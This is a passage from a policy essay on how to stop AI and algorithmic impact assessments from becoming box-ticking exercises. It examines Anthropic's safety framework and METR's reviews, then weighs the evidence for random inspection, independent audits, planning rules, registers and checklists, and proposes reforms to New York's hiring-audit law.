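The table lists activities in the middle column and results in the right-hand column. Anthropic could finish every activity and still be unable to show any of the results, which would be an outcome gap. It must also report on its progress, with a review by at least one outside expert. But meeting the threshold doesn't oblige it to pause. Its remaining promise to delay would apply only if there were clear evidence that no competitor was close, which would be hard to find in late 2026. In its November filing, the company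 was still "evaluating the implications".

The outside reviews are a real check, but they have limits similar to those in the Gujarat experiment. METR repeated a calculation from private figures, much as the engineering colleges repeated the auditors' readings in Gujarat. In May, METR (2026) also judged that the section on automated research in Anthropic's previous risk report didn't adequately support its conclusion, and expected Anthropic to revise the public version.

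But Anthropic decides how much the public can see of METR's work. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Its reason, that the information could speed up other developers, is plausible, but the public has to take METR's word for much of the analysis. METR could at least disclose that the redactions existed and whether they mattered to its conclusions. Anthropic had even more control over *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). It could have vetoed publication, though it made no redactions and METR changed none of its conclusions.

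### When a framework binds a company

A framework binds a company if some possible test result would make it do something it would rather not do. Otherwise, the framework only describes what the company was already planning. Publishing that description can still be useful, although disclosure by itself doesn't stop a project. Anthropic's 186-page August report revealed a model more capable than any the company had released, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026). The writer Zvi Mowshowitz had been sceptical of such reports but changed his mind because this one contained alarming details that the company could have withheld (Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*).

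The threshold's definition must stay fixed long enough to produce an unwelcome result. Anthropic revised it in April 2026 and again in July, a week before the date that the August report covered. Under the July revision, the threshold would not be met if AI was helping a great deal but overall progress was steady or slowing for other reasons. That is a fair reading of a threshold meant to detect runaway acceleration, and Anthropic admits that the idea "has proven difficult to operationalize". There is no evidence that the company made the change to avoid the threshold, which it declared met four months later. But a rule applying new definitions only to later reports would have removed that suspicion.

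Someone who doesn't gain from going ahead also needs a say. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the officer in charge of the policy decide whether a risk assessment is good enough. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to represent the company's public mission, have to approve the report only if the case for going ahead relies heavily on rivals' models being dangerous too. The Trust can also demand an outside review, but according to Mowshowitz it had not done so by August. About once a year a third party checks whether Anthropic has followed the policy, but this review "will focus on procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes", so an auditor working to those terms could have passed the Nimrod safety case.

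Tougher consequences also give organizations a reason to avoid triggering them. Under the old policy, admitting that a model had crossed a threshold could have meant a pause, which gave Anthropic a strong reason to find that it hadn't, just as a Canadian department has a reason to stay below level III. The admission has much milder consequences under the new policy, and Anthropic did make it. But it did so in a share prospectus, where misleading investors can lead to lawsuits, and Zinner found no separate announcement in the company's newsroom or on its policy page. Securities law may have prompted the admission more than the framework did.

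Better evidence would be Anthropic postponing a training run because of the November determination, or stopping its own staff from using a model. The company has promised further reports but has not announced that it has done either.

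## Which design features resist box-ticking, and how good is the evidence?

Anthropic writes its own safety framework, judges its own risk assessments and controls how much of the outside reviews the public can see. Most proposals for preventing box-ticking would take at least one of these powers away from the organisation that completes the form. The evidence is strongest for measurement by someone the organisation doesn't control and for inspections it can't predict. It is much weaker for public registers and for checklists designed with their users, and hardly anyone has tested any of these features on algorithmic systems.

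### Outside measurement and random inspection

The strongest evidence for any design feature comes from the Gujarat experiment, which tested a package of random assignment of auditors, central payment and rechecks. The package cut auditors' false reports of compliance by about 80%, at nearly twice the fee per audit.

Random inspection reaches firms that have filed nothing. It also makes the effect of inspections easier to measure. Inspectors usually go where someone has complained or been hurt, and injuries tend to fall after an unusually bad year whether or not an inspector visits. *OSHA Inspections Low Cost RCT Summary* (2014) therefore warns that an ordinary comparison of inspected and uninspected workplaces can be highly inaccurate.

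From 1996 to 2006, California's workplace safety agency, Cal/OSHA, randomly selected some workplaces in dangerous industries to inspect. *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 of these firms with 409 similar ones from the same industries and regions. Inspections reduced injuries by 9.4% and the cost of injuries by 26%, and the improvement lasted at least five years.

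In testimony to Congress under the same title, Levine (2012) explained why the team counted insurance claims by injured workers instead of using the injury logs that employers must keep. Inspectors often tell firms to keep fuller logs, so a firm could become safer and still record more injuries. A regulator that starts inspecting AI developers' incident logs should likewise expect more reported incidents at first.

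The inspections did no detectable harm to the firms. They raised sales by an estimated 0.2%, but the confidence interval runs from −8.4% to 8.8%, so the study can't rule out a large drop in sales. The average firm's injury claims cost $25,253 a year, and a 26% cut would save about $33,000 over five years. Levine also estimates savings of $98,000 to $197,000, but that range relies on executives' estimates of indirect costs such as lost production.

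The US Department of Labor's review of the study, which has the same title, rated the evidence as "moderate". Cal/OSHA picked the firms at random, but the researchers didn't have the list it picked from, so they built their own comparison group. That group may include firms that Cal/OSHA selected but inspectors decided not to visit. Injury trends in the two groups were similar before the inspections, which makes a large error less likely.

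The study measured only what happened at inspected firms, so it doesn't show whether the possibility of a visit made other firms more careful. A city with few inspectors would depend heavily on that deterrence. Its inspectors would also need more expertise than someone checking for an unguarded saw, because they would have to work out from a hiring tool's records how it treated applicants.

### Promises, threats and false statements

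A regulator can save on inspections by encouraging firms to police themselves. The US Environmental Protection Agency reduces or waives penalties for companies that find, disclose and correct their own violations. In *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, Short and Toffel (2010) studied when firms' commitments to police themselves lead to real changes, using data from 1993 to 2003 on American industrial plants covered by the Clean Air Act.

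Plants were more likely to follow through on commitments to self-regulate when regulators watched them and their competitors closely, and when they had made the commitment without an explicit threat of sanctions. Ruvinsky, in *Virtue or Else*, sums this up as regulators' "watchful eyes more than their shaking fists". But regulators probably threaten the plants they already distrust, so the threats may not have caused the weaker follow-through. Plants with poor compliance records were also less likely to follow through, so voluntary commitments seem least reliable from the organisations that most need to improve. Short and Toffel conclude that self-regulation can't replace enforcement.

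Liability for false statements is a narrower threat, because it makes lying riskier without punishing an organisation for reporting bad news. There is little evidence that it works. Most American companies that later corrected their accounts had wrongly declared their financial controls effective, despite the legal risk. Anthropic admitted in its share prospectus that it had met a risk threshold, which is more encouraging but is only one case.

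The likely drawback is vaguer writing, since a claim like "we take fairness seriously" is nearly impossible to prove false. A form can limit this by asking for checkable facts, such as the test date, the number of cases and the software version.

### Requiring a plan

Impact assessments are a form of management-based regulation, which Coglianese and Lazer's *Management-Based Regulation* (2003) distinguishes from more familiar kinds of rules. Under this approach, a food regulator requires each meat plant to plan how it will prevent contamination. More familiar rules would require a particular oven or limit the bacteria in the finished meat.

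Since the late 1990s, American meat and poultry plants have had to map their production in a flowchart, identify what could go wrong at each stage, and pick the points where they can control the danger. They must set a limit at each of these points, such as a minimum cooking temperature, then monitor it, correct any breach and keep records.

Coglianese and Lazer recommend planning rules where firms differ too much for one technique to suit them all and where results are hard to measure. Both conditions apply to many algorithmic systems. But when results are hard to measure, a bad plan is also hard to recognise, and a firm has little reason to list a hazard that no inspector would notice.

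In 2000 and 2001, the US Department of Agriculture closely reviewed 47 plants and found significant violations at 44, mostly because the plants had not analysed their hazards fully. Yet after the rules took effect, Salmonella in meat became 10% to 60% less common, depending on the product. Illnesses from seven major food-borne bacteria fell by 23% between 1996 and 2001.

An incomplete plan may still make a plant safer. But these figures compare results before and after a reform that introduced limits on Salmonella as well as planning, so the planning may not have caused the improvement.

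Regulators also struggled to check the plans. Agriculture Department inspectors were in the plants continuously, but they could judge only whether a plant followed its plan, not whether the plan was any good. Officials in the two largest inspection offices said they might need five more years to review every plan. Inspectors from the Food and Drug Administration visited seafood processors once a year, and about half the time the processor wasn't making the product they had come to check, so they could review only the paperwork. Canada approved seafood plans in advance, which is safer but takes more staff.

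*Are management-based regulations effective?* (Bennear, 2007) provides better evidence. In the 1990s, 14 American states made manufacturers plan how to reduce toxic chemicals. Bennear compared just over 31,000 plants and found that those under planning rules cut their releases more than the others and were more likely to reduce pollution at its source. A later study, *The Impact of Voluntary Programs on Polluting Behavior*, followed nearly 6,500 plants over 16 years and found that pollution-prevention programmes lowered releases by 11% to 15%.

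However, plants report their own releases, and *The Impact of Quasi-Regulatory Mechanisms on Polluting Behavior* points out that closer monitoring can raise or lower the reported figures, depending on whether regulators can verify them. Manufacturers may also have had more to gain than most users of algorithms. A plant that discovers it is wasting an expensive chemical saves money by stopping, whereas an employer that discovers bias in its hiring tool may only face legal trouble.

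### Scope records and public registers

A rule can require an organisation to explain in writing why it thinks a system is exempt, and let outsiders challenge the explanation. This would take perhaps a page per system, and it would have helped in New York, where researchers couldn't tell exempt employers from those ignoring the law. But nobody seems to have measured whether it makes organisations classify their systems more honestly. It also works only if organisations that consider themselves outside the rule have to file too, which the EU's AI Act doesn't fully require.

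The best-known successful public register is the American Toxics Release Inventory, which publishes how much of each listed chemical a plant releases. Fung and O'Rourke report in *Reinventing Environmental Regulation from the Grassroots Up* that releases fell by 45% between 1988 and 1995. They credit public pressure, which was strongest on the worst polluters. But the inventory began nationwide, so there was no comparison group, and other environmental rules changed during those years.

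Residents can compare two factories by the pounds of a chemical they release. Most AI registers contain descriptions that don't allow this, so a register would need standard figures, such as error rates or the number of successful appeals, to create the same pressure.

### Staff and affected people

An expert with a permanent job can keep asking questions after the form is finished. Employers that appointed full-time diversity staff later had more women and black men in management, and Homeland Security's privacy office helped it produce much better privacy assessments than the State Department did. Neither case tested a formal power to stop a project. Such a power could backfire if colleagues stopped telling the expert about their plans. The main cost is salaries, which a small city or start-up may be unable to afford.

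People affected by a system may notice harms that experts miss. Amsterdam's welfare council opposed the city's fraud-detection software before a live trial found it biased. But the city was free to ignore the council, and one case can't show how often such groups are right. Consultation also takes time, and AI developers told researchers they lacked the resources and methods to do it well.

### Checklists that practitioners help to write

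Those developers took part in the project described in *Co-Designing Checklists to Understand Organizational Challenges and Opportunities around Fairness in AI* (Madaio, Stark and colleagues, 2020). The researchers wanted to avoid a mistake from aviation, where manufacturers often wrote the checklists and airlines seldom adapted them. Pilots skipped items that seemed redundant and sometimes missed essential ones. The researchers designed a fairness checklist with 48 practitioners from 12 technology companies, through interviews and 27 workshops.

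Participants said that a few committed people did fairness work unpaid. One felt like an "annoying squeaky wheel" for raising concerns. Participants thought an official checklist would give such people a proper moment to object, provided it came when the team was already pausing and senior managers supported it.

Some worried that numerical targets would be "easy to game", so the checklist asks teams to "scrutinize" their plans and define their own fairness criteria. That may start a useful discussion, but an outsider can't easily check whether a team scrutinised anything. The first version was also long, with six stages of six to 14 items each, so at least 36 in total, compared with 19 on the surgical checklist.

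The study recorded what practitioners wanted but did not test whether the checklist made any system fairer. A follow-up by Madaio, Chen and colleagues, *Tinker, Tailor, Configure, Customize*, examined how practitioners adapt the checklist to their own work, because a general-purpose list can be too vague to use.

In *Engaged AI Governance*, Jarvers and Papakyriakopoulos (2026) asked which legal duties engineers find worthwhile. In November 2025, eight employees of an AI start-up spent 90 minutes on 14 duties from the EU's AI Act. They suggested how to meet each one, then charted the suggestions by impact and effort.

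| Duties | Impact | Effort | What the team thought |
|---|---|---|---|
| Informing users and human oversight | High | Low | They help users, and much was already in place |
| Logging and performance testing | High | High | They help engineers to find faults |
| Technical documentation, data governance and risk management | Low | High | They serve auditors, or the law is unclear |

Jarvers and Papakyriakopoulos conclude that teams take a duty seriously when they see how it helps users or their own work, and that they risk treating it as box-ticking when it seems to serve only auditors. The workshop helped some participants see those benefits, and one said governance now seemed "less like a necessary evil".

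But the popular duties may change systems the least. The team already wanted better logs to trace errors that customers reported, and a later check found that its product already gave users enough information about the AI. Formal risk management could reveal harm to people who aren't customers, which engineers might otherwise have no reason to look for. A regulator that dropped the unpopular duties could lose the ones with the most potential to change a system.

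The study covered one company, which had chosen to prepare early and had no high-risk products. One of the researchers was also the company's AI governance officer, so colleagues may have held back criticism. Even after the workshop, seven of the eight participants agreed that governance competed with product quality for time and resources.

### Checks on the running system

A form describes a system only as it was on the day someone filled it in. *Governance-as-Code* (Paul and Nandy, 2026) presents software that applies 43 checks to a generative AI system before each release and while people are using it. One check detects changes to the documents a chatbot searches and triggers a new assessment. At one company, three such changes in six weeks had raised the chatbot's share of false answers from 3.2% to 7.1%, and nobody had reassessed it.

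The software found all eight problems that a manual audit had found in the chatbot, and all four in a second system. The chatbot audit took 18 hours instead of 72, and people spent 14 of those hours reviewing the failures the software flagged.

The AI Act requires an "appropriate" level of robustness without giving a number. Paul and Nandy turn this into a minimum pass rate on a set of simulated attacks:

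required pass rate = the larger of (industry floor) and (provider's claimed rate − permitted drop)

Suppose the floor is 90%, the provider claims 97%, and the permitted drop is three points. The system must then resist 94% of the attacks. If the provider claims only 92%, the requirement falls to 90%, because 92 minus 3 is below the floor. A provider can therefore make its own test easier by claiming less, but only down to the floor.

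Some of the checks are automated box-ticking. One passes if the company behind the underlying model has published a machine-readable summary of its training data, even if the summary is inaccurate. The software assumes that someone has already classified the system correctly. The evidence is weak because its designers tested it on only two systems. But Amsterdam's experience also suggests that live operation can reveal problems that earlier tests miss.

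### When one safeguard weakens another

Publishing completed forms makes it easier to find missing systems and compare organisations, but it discourages candour, as happened with the vendors' FactSheets. A regulator could publish a few standard figures and collect the full account confidentially. The public would then have to trust the regulator to read the full account, and New York's experience gives little reason for that trust.

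Liability for harm can also discourage a firm from looking for it. Reducing penalties for firms that report and fix their own violations can help, but when environmental regulators have offered this, companies have tended to disclose breaches of reporting rules rather than serious emissions.

Wider coverage can also produce more box-ticking. If a city required a scope record for every spreadsheet, staff would soon copy the same sentence into all of them. A short list of uses that always need a record, such as ranking job applicants, would avoid most of this.

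### Outcome standards, lawsuits or a dull form

Some critics would regulate results instead of procedures. Coglianese and Lazer think this works where a regulator can measure results cheaply, because each firm can find its own way to meet the standard. For example, New York could ban any hiring tool with an impact ratio below 0.8.

But outcome standards depend on honest measurement as much as impact assessments do, as the false readings in Gujarat showed. Firms can also meet a standard without achieving its purpose. An employer could set its hiring tool to pass almost everyone, which would bring the ratio close to 1, and then let biased recruiters reject people. Outcome standards suit results that officials can count soon and check independently, such as benefit refusals overturned on appeal, but they are a poor way to prevent rare disasters like the Nimrod fire.

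Lawsuits alone are unreliable, although relying on them would spare careful firms the paperwork. Rejected applicants rarely know that software harmed them, and American judges have often accepted an employer's procedures as proof of fairness. The Californian study also suggests that making firms pay for harm isn't enough, because inspections reduced workers' injuries even though employers and their insurers already paid for them. Levine adds that if the safety rules were mostly useless, enforcing them would have raised costs without preventing many injuries.

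Defenders of paperwork reply that even a dull form leaves a record and costs little. The court that examined South Wales Police's use of facial recognition could identify gaps in the force's assessments because the force had written them down. Bennear's results suggest that a planning rule can be better than none, though evidence from meat plants shows that many plans are poor.

This is a good argument for a short form that someone may later check, but a weak one for a long form that nobody reads. PLOS ONE's unread checklist achieved very little, and the Nimrod safety case gave false reassurance. A dull form is worth keeping if it takes little time, records facts that an inspector could verify, and doesn't give its author legal protection just for filling it in.

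### How the features compare

In the table, "strong" means a randomised trial and "moderate" means a comparison of similar organisations over time. "Weak" covers before-and-after figures, individual cases and opinions. Most of the evidence comes from other fields, so each feature is less certain to work for algorithms than its grade suggests.

| Feature | Best evidence | Grade | Main cost or risk |
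|---|---|---|---|
| Independent auditors with rechecks | Gujarat's factories | Strong | Higher fees and access to data |
| Random inspection | 409 Californian firms and 409 similar ones | Moderate | Skilled inspectors |
| Required planning | About 31,000 plants, some under state planning rules | Moderate | Experts to review the plans |
| Expert staff with authority | Diversity staff in 708 workplaces, and two privacy cases | Moderate for staff, untested for a power to stop projects | Salaries |
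| Central public register | Falling releases of toxic chemicals | Weak | Less candid answers |
| Liability for false statements | Financial reporting | Weak | Vague answers |
| Checklists designed with users | Practitioners' opinions | Weak | Items that suit users better than the public |
| Participation by affected people | Amsterdam's welfare council | Weak | Time, and advice that the organisation can ignore |
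| Checks on the running system | Two generative AI systems, and Amsterdam's live trial | Weak | Problems that nobody wrote a check for |
| Recorded scope decisions | None | Untested | Routine filings that nobody challenges |

### Redesigning New York's hiring-audit law

New York's Local Law 144 could combine several of these features. Each change below addresses a failure that researchers or state auditors found, or a weakness in the audit rules.

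| Change | Failure it addresses |
|---|---|
| Cover any tool that scores, ranks or filters applicants, whatever weight the employer gives it | Employers can exempt themselves by calling the score a minor factor |
| Make larger employers file a signed declaration in a public register, listing their tools and any exemption they claim | Nobody can tell an exempt employer from one that is ignoring the law |
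| Have the city assign auditors and pay them from a fund financed by employers | Employers choose and pay their own auditors |
| Make employers keep each applicant's score and outcome, the cutoff and the software version, and make auditors use these records | Some audits used random scores or data pooled from other employers |
| Calculate ratios at the employer's real cutoff, and publish the selection rate of applicants whose sex or race is unknown | Median scores and missing data can hide a disparity |
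| Have the auditor send the results directly to the register | Some employers paid for an audit and then didn't publish it |
| Inspect a random sample of employers, including those that claim an exemption or have filed nothing | The city relied on complaints and reviewed only employers that had posted audits |
| Repeat the calculation after a major software update | A yearly audit may describe a version that nobody uses any more |
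| If a ratio is below 0.8 and chance is an unlikely explanation, make the employer fix the tool, justify it or stop using it within six months | The law requires no action, whatever the audit finds |

The last change needs the condition about chance because an employer with few applicants could easily get a ratio below 0.8 by bad luck.

The number of inspections the city needs depends on how much employers expect an audit to cost them. Suppose a year of unaudited use brings the current maximum fine of about $550,000, inspectors recognise 80% of such violations when they inspect, and an audit costs $20,000. Inspecting about 5% of employers a year would then make the audit cheaper than the expected fine, since 0.05 × 0.8 × $550,000 is $22,000. But an employer that also expects a bad audit result to bring $100,000 in legal costs would comply only if the city inspected about 27% of employers.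 The city could inspect fewer employers if it raised the fines or directed some inspections at employers whose job advertisements or software contracts contradict their declarations.

The redesign would cost more than the present law, and employers might respond by dropping their tools. To find out whether dropping them helps applicants, the city could also ask the employers it inspects for selection rates in jobs where people do the screening.

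The city could also introduce the assigned auditors in stages, choosing at random which employers get them in the first year. Inspectors could then recheck a sample of audits from both groups, as the engineering colleges did in Gujarat, and compare how often the reports were wrong. If the city collected hiring records from both groups, it could see whether better audits changed who was hired.
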